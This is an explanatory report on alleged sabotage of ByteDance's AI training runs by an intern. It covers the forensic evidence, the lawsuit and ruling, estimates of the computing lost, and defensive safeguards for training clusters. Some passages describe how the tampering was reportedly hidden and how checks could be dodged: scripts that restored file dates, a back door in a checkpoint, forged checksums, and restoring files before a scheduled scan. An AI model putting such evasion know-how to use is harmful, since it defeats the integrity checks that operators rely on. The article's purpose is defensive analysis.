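After months of failed debugging, the team settled on a suspect in two days. According to the colleagues' statement, as 字母榜 relays it, a team member investigating faults on the morning of 30 July 2024 noticed odd code in PyTorch's data-loading code. The file, inside a container on one machine, was the shuffling routine, which someone had altered to take its seed from the clock.

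凤凰网科技 calls the discovery accidental. *双面田柯宇* describes a more methodical search. A senior operations engineer was examining a machine that kept failing and had got as far as the libraries inside its container. Both accounts could be right, because the engineer was looking for a fault and may well have found the tampering by accident.

In both versions, a person found the change by reading an installed file. No account mentions an alarm. According to People Matters, a human-resources news site, ByteDance said that disruptions to training prompted an internal review, which uncovered Tian's actions.

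The altered routine could not explain most of the problems the team was investigating. Shuffling by the clock doesn't make processes stall and is unlikely to cause frequent loss spikes. If the team had repaired only this file, Goku would probably have kept breaking down.

### The login record

The team reported the discovery that day and checked who had logged in to the machine. Only its owner and Tian had. The team leader asked Tian why, and he said he had just wanted to study the code. The team had no further direct evidence, so it set the matter aside for the day.

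A login shows that someone had access to a machine, but not that he changed anything on it. It is less suspicious if people often logged in to one another's machines for ordinary reasons. Suppose somebody altered the file without logging in, and 30 innocent colleagues were able to use the machine. If each had a one-in-ten chance of logging in during the relevant period, at least one of them would appear in the log 96 percent of the time. If each had a one-in-a-hundred chance, that would fall to 26 percent. ByteDance could work out the real chance from the logs of its other machines.

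Logins by Tian on several tampered machines would be much stronger evidence. If he had a one-in-ten chance of logging in to any given machine, the chance that he had logged in to every one of five tampered machines by coincidence would be one in 100,000. Investigators would still have to consider that he belonged to the debugging group, which gave him a reason to log in to failing machines. The press accounts report the login record of only one machine.

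Tian's reported answer is more useful than the log entry. If his colleagues quoted him correctly, he confirmed that he had been on the machine, so it is unlikely that somebody else had used his account. The answer was also strange, because PyTorch's source code is public and he didn't need a colleague's machine to read it. He may have meant Goku's own code, which could have interested him as the leader of a neighbouring project. But he was in the debugging group, so it would have been easier to say that he was helping to look for the fault, and he is not reported to have said that.

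*双面田柯宇* adds that Tian logged in during the period when the fault occurred. That would strengthen the case, but no other account gives the login time. A summary above the article says that colleagues caught him in the act on 30 July, but the article itself does not describe this, and no account reports that anyone saw Tian change a file.

### The scripts in Tian's directory

On 31 July another team member found a large amount of suspicious code in Tian's personal directory. Everyone who had been debugging stopped other work that day to analyse it and compare it with the previous months' failures. ByteDance's security staff then questioned Tian, in August according to 虎嗅网. The colleagues say he answered calmly, as if the matter had nothing to do with him, which is weak evidence either way.

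The file names reported in the press prove little. One was "kill", an ordinary name for a program that stops jobs, which researchers often write for their own work. Another was "clip_grad", which is also the name of a real PyTorch file that someone studying PyTorch might well copy. The files' contents matter much more, and the colleagues say they included altered calculations and scripts for installing those calculations on other machines.

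The "kill" script also fits Tian's account. If it was the program he had GPT write, it supports the colleagues' claim that the directory held his working files, but not their claim that he attacked Goku.

Possessing a script that could do serious damage does not prove that its owner used it. Investigators would also need a record of it running or a copy of its output on an affected machine. The altered shuffling routine may provide that evidence. 凤凰网科技 reports that some files in the directory dealt with distributed sampling, the part of PyTorch that the team had found altered the day before. If the files matched the altered code line for line, including any unusual spacing or comments, the two almost certainly had a common source.

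Tian could still have copied the altered file from the machine while studying its code, as he said he was doing. But 快科技 also reports that he had scripts for installing altered files and for restoring their original dates, which studying the code would not explain. The press accounts include no line-by-line comparison.

### Matching the scripts to the failures

A match between a script and a failure is only strong evidence if the failure would be unusual without the script. The following ratio measures this:

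strength of the match = chance of the failure if the script was running ÷ chance of the failure if it was not

At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a healthy run on 800 GPUs would be interrupted at least once in 93 percent of weeks. Even if a script that stops processes were certain to interrupt a run every week, an interruption that week would be only about 1.07 times as likely (1 ÷ 0.93) with the script as without it, so it would be almost no evidence of sabotage. A failure that occurs in only one healthy run in fifty could be up to 50 times as likely with sabotage as without it.

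| What the script reportedly did | Failure it could explain | How common that failure is without tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped chosen jobs or processes | Jobs that end without warning | Very common |
| Made a process miss a very small share of exchanges | Stalls every few hours, although every machine passes its tests | Single stalls are common, weeks of them are not |
| Enlarged gradients but reported normal values | Loss spikes with a normal gradient norm | Uncommon, though bad data or a bug could cause them |
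| Reversed some updates on some processes | Copies of the weights that drift apart | Rare |
| Turned invalid values into zeros | Ruined models that go on training for days | Rare |

The last two would be the best matches, but only if somebody had recorded those failures before the team found the scripts. Press accounts don't report that anyone had compared Goku's copies of the weights. Enlarged gradients are also a weaker match than they seem, because AdamW largely cancels a constant doubling.

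The four files numbered 18 to 21 allow a more exact test. If the numbers stand for the odds the colleagues describe, a dated list of Goku's stalls should show that switching to a lower-numbered file roughly doubled the stall rate for each step down in number. Ordinary wear would be unlikely to cause such large jumps.

When the team compared the scripts with its notes, its members were exhausted and already had a suspect. Goku had also failed so often that almost any destructive script would have resembled something in the notes. A fairer test would have had engineers who had not seen the scripts sort the failures first, or would have run each script on a clean machine to see whether the same failure appeared. There is no report that anyone did either.

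### Tian's account of being found out

On the podcast, Tian described only what happened after his colleagues found him out. He said he explained the whole affair at the large meeting in late July, which ByteDance held on Feishu, its own software for chat and video calls. He recalled ending with "I solemnly apologise to everyone attending this meeting." DoNews also quotes him as saying that he quickly lost his access, even to Feishu.

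If all this is right, he must have either spoken before he lost access or joined the meeting some other way. A lot would also have happened in one day, since by the colleagues' dates the team found and analysed the scripts on 31 July too.

What he confessed to at the meeting is unclear. He may have admitted only to stopping one intern's jobs, as he does now. But he also says he apologised for wasting everyone's time, and such a large meeting makes more sense if many people had been trying to find the cause of the faults. The company could also have called a large meeting because a quarrel between interns had escalated. The press accounts don't include any attendee's description of the meeting.

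People Matters reports that ByteDance told the intern's university that he had repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the investigation. That conflicts with a full confession in July. If he admitted stopping the jobs but denied everything else, that would fit both his memory that he "never denied" his conduct and the company's complaint that he did.

### Could someone else have done it?

The login record also includes the machine's owner, but according to *双面田柯宇* the machine belonged to core members of Goku, who had no obvious reason to ruin their own training. A more serious possibility is that somebody else changed the file without leaving an entry in the log.

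The colleagues say Tian's scripts used administrator rights. Someone with those rights can usually delete or rewrite entries in a log stored on the same machine, but not in a copy already sent elsewhere. None of the accounts specifies where this log was stored. A culprit would normally want to remove his own name, and would add another person's only to frame him. The log is therefore better evidence that Tian was there than that he was alone.

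The alleged back door also weakens the log. If a folder on the shared disk could pass commands to other machines, as the colleagues claim, anyone able to write to that folder might have altered PyTorch without logging in. The date on the altered file would not help if a script had restored it. (Linux keeps a separate record of when a file's details last changed, which an ordinary reset of the date doesn't hide, but a skilled user with administrator rights can falsify that too.)

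The colleagues say members of the group could write in one another's folders, so someone else could have put the scripts in Tian's directory. A file's listed owner and date are both weak evidence, because an administrator can change them. It is also unclear from the accounts whether the team searched anyone else's directory.

But anyone framing Tian would have had to write a large set of scripts, install at least one altered file on a machine Tian had visited, and, by a remarkable coincidence, choose an intern who really had been interfering with a colleague's jobs, as Tian later admitted. Tian doesn't claim he was framed. According to reports from 2024, he blamed another intern, but in 2026 he named no other culprit for the altered file.

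The March record from ByteDance's internal code store is separate evidence. Git lets users enter any author name, but a company's server normally also records which account submitted a change. Someone who tampered only with the Goku machine could not have altered that record. If the server's record shows Tian's account, it connects him to the code that added noise to T5, months before anyone suspected him.

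If the colleagues described the evidence truthfully, Tian is by far the most likely person to have altered the file found on 30 July. The evidence for how many of Goku's failures he caused is much weaker, because ordinary faults were also stopping the same runs. A second person may have caused some of the failures, although no account includes evidence of this.

### What has not been published

ByteDance presumably has most of the material that could settle these questions. It may have shown some of it to the court, but the following has not appeared in public:

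- **Full login records.** Dated records for all of Goku's machines from May to July would show whether Tian repeatedly visited machines shortly before they failed.
- **The complete scripts.** The press has reproduced only short excerpts, so outsiders can't test the programs or compare them with the altered files.
- **Records of Goku's runs after 31 July.** If the scripts caused most of the trouble, the stops should have fallen sharply once the team removed them. At the earlier rate of one stop every two and a half hours, a day with two stops or fewer would occur about once in 260 days. A few days of records would therefore be enough to show a change, though not who had installed the scripts.
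- **A verified record of the questioning.** The October 2024 post on GitHub linked to what it called a recording of Tian's questioning, but the 2026 press accounts rely on the colleagues' description of it.
- **Tian's exchanges with GPT.** He could support his own version by releasing them, since they should show whether he asked only for a program that stopped or froze jobs.
- **An independent forensic report.** An outside examiner would need untouched copies of the machine's container and of Tian's directory.

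*双面田柯宇* says that security staff and engineers preserved the scripts on 31 July, while 字母榜 says only that a team member found them. Neither says whether anyone saved the container. If the team deleted it to get Goku running again, an examiner would have only whatever copies or screenshots the colleagues made that morning.

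## The dismissal, the lawsuit and the value put on the loss

ByteDance ended Tian's internship agreement in August 2024, soon after his colleagues found the altered code, and made him leave the premises. ByteDance did not tell all its staff why until November, and it sued him later that month.

### From dismissal to lawsuit

ByteDance had reported Tian to his university and two industry bodies by the time of the company notice on 5 November. 申妈的朋友圈 names the two bodies as 阳光诚信联盟, the Trust and Integrity Enterprise Alliance, and 企业反舞弊联盟, the Enterprise Anti-Fraud Alliance. Chinese companies use such alliances to warn one another about people they dismissed for misconduct, so a report can make it harder for someone to get a job at another large company.

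It is unclear how much these reports harmed Tian. According to 虎嗅网, a company that develops large AI models offered him a job and later withdrew the offer. The company may have heard about him from one of the alliances, but by October 2024 it could also have read about the case in the news. Nobody has published what Peking University did with the report, but 凤凰网 reports that Tian finished his master's degree there in the summer of 2025.

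ByteDance initially planned to leave the matter to the university because Tian was still a student, according to company insiders cited by 申妈的朋友圈. They say it changed its mind because of his repeated denials and his complaint to the police. The company concluded that he had not understood what he had done, and sued to show that it was serious and to deter others. Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service, gives the same explanation in English.

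If the insiders are right, recovering money was not the main purpose of the lawsuit, which would explain why ByteDance sued for more than most students could pay. Insurance Journal (2024) noted that Chinese companies and their employees often sue one another, but that a suit against an intern for so much money was unusual.

### The claims and the first ruling

The Haidian court accepted the case on 25 November 2024. The table compares what ByteDance asked for with what the court reportedly decided.

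| | ByteDance's claim | First ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Losses from wrongful interference | 8 million yuan | Rejected |
| Reasonable expenses | 20,000 yuan | Unclear, though Tian says the award covers legal costs |
| Public apology | Yes | Rejected |
| Breach of contract | Not in the reported claims | 500,000 yuan |
| Internship pay | Not in the reported claims | Tian forfeits all of it |

The breach, the 500,000 yuan and the lost pay are the best-supported details of the ruling, because Bloomberg saw it and reported all three in October 2026. The evidence that the court rejected the claims for 8 million yuan and an apology is weaker. 凤凰网科技 reports this as fact, but 虎嗅网 attributes it to Tian. His version is plausible, since he would gain little by misdescribing a ruling that ByteDance also has, and ByteDance would have had less reason to appeal if it had won on these points.

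Neither the court's reasoning nor the date of the ruling is public. DoNews writes that the NeurIPS award came shortly after ByteDance won in court. That would put the ruling in the nine days between the acceptance of the suit and 4 December 2024, which is almost certainly wrong. In July 2026, 申妈的朋友圈 described the suit in detail without mentioning a ruling, so the result was probably not widely known by then.

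ByteDance appealed. 凤凰网科技's article makes clear that this is the same case at second instance, although one of its headings has the company "suing again". 字母榜 reported the appeal as pending on 16 October. Chinese appeal courts normally have to decide a case within three months of registering it, but the court's president can extend this. If the court was keeping to the usual limit, it registered the case no earlier than mid-July 2026.

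A first-instance judgment has no legal force in China while an appeal is pending. The appeal court can uphold the award, change it or send the case back for a new trial. Tian has said he accepts the 500,000 yuan and considers it fair. According to DoNews, he says he told the company that he was not the great villain the rumours made him out to be, but never that he had done nothing wrong.

### Is the pay part of the 500,000 yuan?

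Most reports describe the lost pay as a second penalty. 凤凰网, relaying the Bloomberg story, reported that the court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan and also took away all his wages. *双面田柯宇* likewise says he paid the sum and returned his pay. But Tian said on the podcast that the 500,000 yuan exactly equaled his three years of internship pay plus some of the company's legal costs. By his account, the court imposed only one penalty and used his pay to calculate it.

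If the legal costs were the 20,000 yuan that ByteDance had claimed as expenses, his pay came to 480,000 yuan, or about 13,300 yuan a month.

| | If the pay is included | If the pay is extra |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost to Tian | 500,000 yuan | About 980,000 yuan |
| Share of the 8 million yuan claimed | 6% | 12% |

Bloomberg's reporters had the ruling, which favours the reading that the court imposed two penalties. But in a short news sentence they could easily have made one sum and the explanation of how the court calculated it sound like two penalties, and the Chinese outlets may have repeated the wording without seeing the ruling. Tian knows what the court ordered, but he benefits from making the penalty sound smaller. The published judgment would settle the question.

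At 13,300 yuan a month, the 8 million yuan that ByteDance wanted would have been 50 years of an intern's pay.

### Claims in tort and in contract

Under Chinese law, a company in ByteDance's position can sue to recover a loss in tort, the law of wrongful harm, or for breach of contract. When the same act is both a tort and a breach, the Civil Code, in force since 2021, lets the injured party choose between them. ByteDance claimed its 8 million yuan as losses from a tort, but the court based its award on breach of contract.

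| | Tort | Breach of contract |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must usually show | A wrongful act, fault, a loss, and that the act caused the loss | An agreement, a breach, and a loss that the breach caused |
| How the court measures the loss | Market price at the time, or another reasonable method | Actual loss and lost profit, but only as far as the other side could have foreseen it when signing |
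| Can the parties fix a sum in advance? | Not usually | Yes, though the court can raise or lower it |

It is unclear how ByteDance's tort claim led to an award for breach. ByteDance may have argued both grounds from the start, or changed its claim during the trial, which Chinese courts can allow.

A contract claim is easier to prove in some respects, because an internship agreement normally requires the intern to follow company rules, and Tian admits that he broke them. If the agreement also required a serious offender to repay his wages and cover the company's legal fees, the court could have reached a figure near 500,000 yuan without deciding how many GPU-hours he had wasted. The agreement is not public, so this is only one possible explanation, but it fits what Tian says about the sum.

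To recover the 8 million yuan, ByteDance had to connect a specific loss to Tian's acts. This would have been difficult even with his scripts as evidence. Goku would have broken down fairly often anyway, its engineers had replaced suspect machines along with any evidence on them, and people rarely record a cause for failures they do not understand. A court can also reduce damages if the injured party's own fault contributed to the loss, and Tian's lawyers could have cited the open folders on the shared storage as ByteDance's fault.

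The rule limiting damages to foreseeable loss may also have hurt ByteDance's case. Tian started in 2021, when the team was not yet training video models on hundreds of GPUs. If his agreement dated from then, he could argue that nobody signing it would have expected a loss of millions. A later renewal would weaken that argument.

Chinese courts sometimes award damages without an exact calculation. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) summarises a case in which companies used AI to process a person's voice without permission. The court set the loss at 250,000 yuan after considering the circumstances, the value of similar products and how often people had played the recordings. It also ordered an apology. The case concerned a personal right, and a public apology is a common remedy for harm to someone's voice, image or reputation. A company that has lost computing time has a weaker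 case for an apology, so the refusal of ByteDance's request for one is not surprising.

The reported rejection of the tort claim does not mean that the judges believed Tian's account of ten days and five stopped jobs. They may have found the acts proved but not the amount, or decided that the contract already covered the matter. The ruling also does not prove everything in the colleagues' statement.

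### Why his status as an intern matters

An ordinary Chinese employee would have had much more protection. Labour law allows an employer to agree penalties with its staff only after paying for special training or under a non-competition clause. An employee who damages the company's property may have to compensate it, but rules from 1994 limit deductions from wages to a fifth of each month's pay. Disputes also have to go to labour arbitration before they can go to court.

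This system usually does not cover students. Under 1995 labour ministry guidance, students who work in their spare time do not count as employed and need no labour contract. Courts therefore tend to treat an internship as an ordinary civil agreement, although they have made exceptions for students close to graduation who were in effect working as regular staff.

Tian might have argued for such an exception, since he had worked on the team for three years and was leading a project on more than a thousand GPUs. But ByteDance went directly to court, and the court decided the case as a breach of contract, which suggests that the judges did not consider him an employee. His status would also help explain why he could lose all his pay, since an employer could hardly have taken back three years of wages from a regular engineer for work he had done.

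### The criminal law

DoNews writes that the court treated the matter as a breach of contract that did not reach the level of criminal law. But a civil court does not decide whether conduct is criminal. Police and prosecutors decide whether to bring a criminal case, and a criminal court decides guilt in a separate trial with a stricter standard of proof.

The most relevant offence is in Article 286 of China's Criminal Law, on damaging computer information systems. It applies to anyone who violates state regulations by deleting, changing, adding to or disrupting the functions of a computer system, if this stops the system from working normally and has serious consequences. It also covers tampering with stored data and programs, and deliberately making or spreading destructive programs. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or more than five if the consequences are especially serious.

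In 2011, China's highest court and its top prosecution office explained what counts as "serious". An act qualifies if it stops the main software or hardware of ten computers from working properly, or if the economic loss reaches 10,000 yuan. The loss includes direct damage to users and the necessary cost of restoring data and functions. The size of the civil award is little help in judging whether Tian's acts would meet this test, because the award may consist mostly of his own pay.

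Prosecutors have used Article 286 against insiders before. In June 2018 a database administrator at Lianjia, a Beijing property agency, used his access to wipe the company's financial system. Lianjia spent about 180,000 yuan to restore it. A court sentenced him to seven years in prison, and an appeal court upheld the sentence in 2020.

Lianjia's loss was less than a fortieth of what ByteDance claimed, but it was far easier to prove. The system stopped working at once, everyone could see the data was gone, and the company had a bill for the repairs. In Goku's case, the engineers could not tell for months whether anyone had interfered.

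The press accounts mention no criminal case against Tian, and the reason is not public.

### What the wasted computing was worth

ByteDance has not published how it arrived at 8 million yuan. A rough estimate needs the number of GPU-hours wasted, a price for each, and something for staff time and delay:

loss = wasted GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour + staff time + cost of delay

When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published the cost of training its V3 model in December 2024, it assumed a rental price of US$2 an hour for an Nvidia H800 GPU. According to *双面田柯宇*, Goku also ran on H800s. At the exchange rate newspapers used for the lawsuit, US$2 was about 14.5 yuan.

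8,000,000 yuan ÷ 14.5 yuan ≈ 550,000 GPU-hours

550,000 GPU-hours ÷ 800 GPUs ≈ 690 hours ≈ 29 days

The amount claimed would thus have paid for about a month of an 800-GPU run, the size that the colleagues' example implies.

| Sum | GPU-hours at US$2 | Time on 800 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 yuan, the first ruling | 34,000 | Less than two days |
| 8 million yuan, the claim | 550,000 | 29 days |
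| US$10 million, the lower rumour | 5 million | 260 days |
| US$30 million, as an example of "tens of millions" | 15 million | More than two years |

If GPUs cost twice as much, each sum would pay for half as much time. But no realistic price would make the rumours consistent with the colleagues' description. Goku's troubles lasted from some point in May until 30 July, which is 91 days at most. Even if all 800 GPUs produced nothing useful in that time, the loss would be about US$3.5 million at the assumed price. The rumoured US$10 million would instead match the rumoured 8,000 GPUs being idle for 26 days.

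How much computing Tian's acts wasted depends on whose account is right. The next table puts a price on five versions, with these assumptions:

- **Tian's account.** He froze all five jobs for eight hours each, and each job used 100 GPUs. At 800 GPUs a job, the loss would be eight times as large.
- **LlamaGen.** The project lost three weeks on 100 GPUs. This is probably too high, since it used fewer than 100 and the damaged T5 affected only one of its models.
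- **Goku, stalls only.** For 45 days, the middle of the "month or two" that the colleagues call the worst, a run stalled every 2.4 hours. By the earlier estimate this wastes about 30 percent of the time, of which ordinary breakdowns would have taken about one percentage point anyway.
- **Goku, worst period lost.** Nothing from those 45 days was usable.
- **Goku, everything lost.** Nothing from the full 91 days was usable.

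| Version | Wasted GPU-hours | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Tian's account | 4,000 | 58,000 yuan |
| LlamaGen | 50,000 | 0.7 million yuan |
| Goku, stalls only | 250,000 | 3.6 million yuan |
| Goku, worst period lost | 864,000 | 12.5 million yuan |
| Goku, everything lost | 1.75 million | 25 million yuan |

The last version is not believable, because a team learns something in three months even on a troubled project, and the colleagues say the early runs lasted a day or two between breakdowns. The two before it are more realistic. The colleagues say meaningful experiments became almost impossible in the worst period, which suggests the higher of the two, but they have not published how many runs they had to throw away.

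Rental prices may also overstate ByteDance's cash loss. If the company owned the GPUs, it had already paid for them, and its costs would have been nearly the same if every run had gone well. It lost the use of the GPUs. A rental price is a fair way to value that in a year when every team wanted more of them, but a court could reasonably ask what else the company would have done with the GPU time.

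Staff time is harder to price because nobody has published salaries or hours. If each engineer cost the company 1 million yuan a year, or about 4,000 yuan per working day, the 90 to 180 shifts that the round-the-clock watch took at a minimum cost between 0.4 and 0.7 million yuan. According to the October 2024 post, nearly 30 people suffered from the tampering. If all of them spent half their time on it for two months, the cost at the same rate was about 2.5 million yuan.

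Adding this to the two realistic versions for Goku gives roughly 4 to 15 million yuan. ByteDance's claim is near the middle of that range, so it looks like a serious estimate if the colleagues are right about what happened. On Tian's account it is far too high, because even if each of his five jobs had used 800 GPUs, the wasted computing would have been worth less than half a million yuan.

The estimate leaves out the delay to Goku, which may have mattered most to the company. Every week without a working model gave Kuaishou's Kling a longer lead. But ByteDance had other teams working on video. According to 虎嗅网, it presented two video models, PixelDance and Seaweed, on 24 September 2024, less than two months after the tampering ended. To claim lost sales, ByteDance would have had to show that Goku would otherwise have become a product sooner. It would also have had to reconcile that claim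 with its public statements that the interference had not affected any commercial project.

Tian told the podcast he was sorry that ByteDance had needed to spend so much on lawyers and on dealing with the publicity. According to 虎嗅网, he thought of the company when the host asked whom he wanted to apologise to.

### The prize and the company

The intern's VAR paper won its NeurIPS award nine days after the court accepted ByteDance's suit against him. TechNode reported that the paper was a joint work of Peking University and ByteDance's commercialization technology department.

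The organisers' policy of judging only scientific merit makes sense for a prize that honours a paper, and withdrawing the award would also have punished four co-authors whom nobody has accused of tampering. Under that policy, however, the award is not evidence of Tian's good conduct. It is also not a precise measure of his contribution, since the second author, Yi Jiang, writes on his own website that he led VAR's development "from initial concept to implementation".

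Tian has called the months after his dismissal an "eternal night". Few investors would talk to him in early 2025. One fund he liked questioned him repeatedly about ByteDance in their final online meeting and then decided not to invest. His first backer was Meng Xing, a partner at the Chinese venture capital firm 5Y Capital (五源资本) and a former executive at the ride-hailing company Didi.

In October 2026, Tian's company had ten people and no public name or product, but it had raised nearly US$30 million. 5Y Capital led the round and IDG Capital joined it, at a valuation of US$200 million including the new money. 智东西, a Chinese technology outlet, converts the investment to 201 million yuan, about 25 times what ByteDance had claimed from Tian and 400 times the award, although the money belongs to the company and not to him.

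The company is developing a world model, an AI system that simulates how the physical world behaves, for uses such as robots and interactive video. Tian wants to build on VAR. He argues that human language can never describe a video perfectly, so his team has made a kind of dictionary of 200,000 symbols for AI to use instead. It plans to train on 100 million hours of video and release the full model in 2027. He says the method can cut the cost of generating a second of video at least tenfold.

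Investors were paying very high prices in this field. According to 虎嗅网, the chipmaker AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy World Labs, another developer of world models, for US$8.2 billion in shares. Those high prices probably helped Tian more than the scandal did, but he said on the podcast that the scandal had also helped by bringing him a great deal of attention. He compared the combined effect of the scandal and the award to a double bonus in a video game.

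In their statement, his former colleagues asked anyone thinking of funding or working with him to speak to people from the projects, read the original records and check independently where the demo's pictures came from. 凤凰网科技 notes that they did not ask for a different judgment. 5Y Capital and IDG Capital confirmed to Bloomberg that they had invested but would not comment further.

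## Which safeguards would have blocked the tampering or exposed it sooner

If the colleagues' account is right, a short program that compared the team's installed software with the original files could have found the altered PyTorch code long before an engineer happened to read it. It would have missed the noise in T5 and the stopped jobs that Tian admits. No single safeguard covers everything the colleagues describe, but several of the most useful ones take little effort to set up.

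### Read-only shared files

The easiest way to protect a shared file is to let everyone read it and only one maintainer change it. For T5, the maintainer could be an automatic download program, because researchers have little reason to edit a published text model. According to *双面田柯宇*, LlamaGen's first author eventually did something similar, and training recovered after he bypassed the shared disk, downloaded a fresh copy and locked its permissions.

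This barely inconveniences researchers, who can still save a modified T5 under a new name. The largest version takes about 45 gigabytes. But permissions may not stop someone with administrator rights on a machine that attaches the disk.

A checksum can reveal that a file has changed even if permissions fail to prevent the change. A program that checks one gigabyte a second can check T5 in 45 seconds. The 160 terabytes of text features from the earlier estimate would take 44 hours on one processor core, but less than half an hour on 100 cores.

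*High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) recommends checksums for shared research clusters. The guide, written for NIST, the US standards agency, also suggests calculating a checksum from a file's details, such as its owner and modification date. That would have been less use here, because Tian's colleagues say the scripts restored those details, but a checksum of the file's contents would still have changed.

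Someone who can replace a file may also be able to replace the checksum stored next to it. In the toy example with two weights, a saboteur could replace the original file's checksum, 11, with the altered file's checksum, −2. A digital signature on the list of checksums prevents this, because only the holder of a secret key can sign the list, while anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

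The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a tool that does this for AI models. It works roughly as follows:

1. The publisher's program calculates a checksum for every file in the model's folder.
2. It signs the list of checksums.
3. Before using the model, another program recalculates the checksums and compares them with the signed list.
4. It also checks that the signature belongs to the expected person or organisation.

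*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the model-signing tool in April 2025, too late for LlamaGen or Goku. The tool accepts models of any size and format. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from Sigstore, the open-source project that supplies one of the signing methods, shows that signing a model and checking it take one command each.

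OpenSSF argues that signatures matter because the team that trains a model is often not the team that uses it. The same problem can arise inside one team, for example if Tian prepared the text features that LlamaGen used. *From Model to Trust* (2025), a talk at the scientific computing conference SciPy, extended signing to datasets, which could include such features. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, approved its paper *Signing ML Artifacts* in September 2025.

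A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are sound. Sharif notes in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that the existing tool covers stored model files but not the origin of training data. Features that Tian had calculated with a damaged T5 and signed himself would have passed every signature check.

A spot check would have worked better. The team could have recalculated the features for ten captions with a newly downloaded T5 and compared them with the saved ones. Noise throughout T5's weights would have changed the features of practically every caption, so ten would have been plenty. If somebody had altered only 1 percent of the saved features, the team would have needed to check about 300 captions for a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one.

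### Fresh containers and matching libraries

If each run starts in a new container built from a fixed image, changes someone made inside the old container do not carry over. Rebuilding the container takes little time. If it had added two minutes to each start, the 1,000-GPU job at ByteDance that started 28 times in ten days would have lost 56 minutes, or 0.4 percent of its time.

Only rebuilding the container would have deleted the evidence, and Tian's alleged installation scripts could have altered the new one too. The team would have needed to compare the files as well as replace them.

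Suppose each of 100 machines calculates one checksum from all its installed libraries and sends it to a central program. Ninety-nine send 7C41, and machine 37 sends E209. The engineers could then find the altered shuffling routine by comparing individual files on machine 37 with those on any other machine. An installed copy of PyTorch is only a few gigabytes, so the check takes seconds.

Comparing the team's libraries at every restart would have suited Goku's problem of one bad machine among a hundred very well. It could have exposed an altered file within hours or days of its installation. Nobody has published when the altered file from 30 July was installed, so we don't know how much time this would have saved.

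The check has weaknesses:

- Comparing the machines only with one another misses a change to all of them. The team would also need to compare them with the original image.
- Somebody with administrator rights on a machine might make the checking program report the expected number. It's safer to read the container's files from outside, using an account that researchers can't control.
- A saboteur could restore the original file before a scheduled check, so the times should be unpredictable. If an altered file is present for two hours a day, one check at a random time each day has a 93 percent chance of finding it within a month.
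- Researchers patch PyTorch for good reasons, and every patch would set off an alarm.

The last problem would be the most annoying. A team could solve it by keeping patches in the project's repository, where Git records who changed what, and adding them to a new image when they are ready. For a quick experiment, a researcher could load a patched copy from a personal folder while other people's runs continued to use the original.

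### Logins and administrator rights

*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a draft of a second NIST guide, recommends letting users reach only the machines the scheduler has assigned to them. The scheduler Slurm has an add-on that refuses logins from anyone without a job on the machine. With that rule, Tian could not have logged in directly to a machine that was running only Goku or only the other intern's job.

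The same draft recommends that users run their own software without administrator rights. They can still install packages and compile custom operators in a personal environment that only their own jobs load. Without administrator rights, Tian normally could not have replaced a PyTorch file installed for everyone on the machine, even if he could log in.

Some debugging does require more access. A workable compromise is to let a researcher request administrator rights on one machine for a few hours. The system records the request and withdraws the rights afterwards. However, the rights must not extend beyond that machine. In their 2024 guide, Guo and colleagues warn that administrator rights on one machine may amount to administrator rights on the whole cluster, depending on its configuration.

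Login limits would have been inconvenient for the Goku project, because engineers in three cities were taking turns investigating its failures. An engineer in Seattle could not have waited for a machine's owner in Beijing to wake up. The project would have needed a list of other people allowed to log in, or an engineer on duty who could grant access.

Tian might well have been on that list. He belonged to the debugging group and knew the training software, so a busy engineer would have had little reason to refuse him. The rule might then have recorded his request without keeping him out. It also wouldn't have protected LlamaGen if the damaged T5 was in a folder he could already write to.

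### Checkpoints that hold only numbers

The colleagues say Tian hid a login back door in a checkpoint. A file format such as Hugging Face's Safetensors would prevent that, because it holds only numbers and a short description of them. A program that reads such a file has no commands to run.

For ordinary checkpoints, PyTorch has a restricted loading mode that is supposed to accept only harmless kinds of data. It did not become the default until January 2025, so researchers had to switch it on at the time of the tampering.

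Even people who used PyTorch's restricted mode were less safe than they thought, because a flaw let a malicious file run commands in that mode. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, listed the flaw in April 2025 and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. It affected all PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1, including every version available when Tian was at ByteDance, and version 2.6 fixed it. According to the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, Ji'an Zhou found the flaw, and PyTorch's documentation had treated the restricted mode as safe.

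Restricted loading inconveniences researchers mainly when it rejects an old checkpoint. Someone who needs that checkpoint soon will be tempted to turn the protection off. It's better to convert old files once, on a separate machine that has no access to shared storage.

A checkpoint format that cannot contain commands would have protected the team against only a small part of the alleged tampering. Such a file can still contain bad weights, and the format would not have closed the other back door described in press accounts, a folder on the shared disk whose contents ran as commands.

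### Records on a separate server

A machine can send a copy of each login entry to a separate server within seconds. Someone who later gets administrator rights on the machine can delete the local entry but not the copy. The machine can also report changes to installed libraries. In their 2025 draft, Guo and colleagues recommend central logging, partly because it makes records easier to keep and manage.

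Such records would have been especially useful on 30 July. The team could have searched all of Goku's machines for Tian's account within minutes. It could also have seen whether he had changed the shuffling routine or only opened it.

Records can also reveal possible tampering before anyone is suspected. Installed libraries should rarely change during a training run, so a change to PyTorch in the middle of one is worth investigating. Monitoring only these files produces few log entries, whereas recording every file a run opens would soon fill the disks.

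Somebody still has to read the alarms, and an engineer on the project would have been a better choice than ByteDance's security staff. The security staff, who watched for outsiders and leaks according to 虎嗅网, might have thought a colleague's edit to PyTorch was routine. The records would also have been less useful if several people shared an account, or if the logging program could not record activity inside the containers. Guo and colleagues mention in the 2024 guide that some security auditing tools have this limitation with containers.

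### Repeatable tests and matching weights

Making every training run exactly repeatable would slow training, but a short daily test avoids most of the slowdown. The team saves one set of weights and one small set of data, trains for 50 steps, and compares the result with a reference from a clean machine. At ten minutes a day, the test would take 0.7 percent of the available time.

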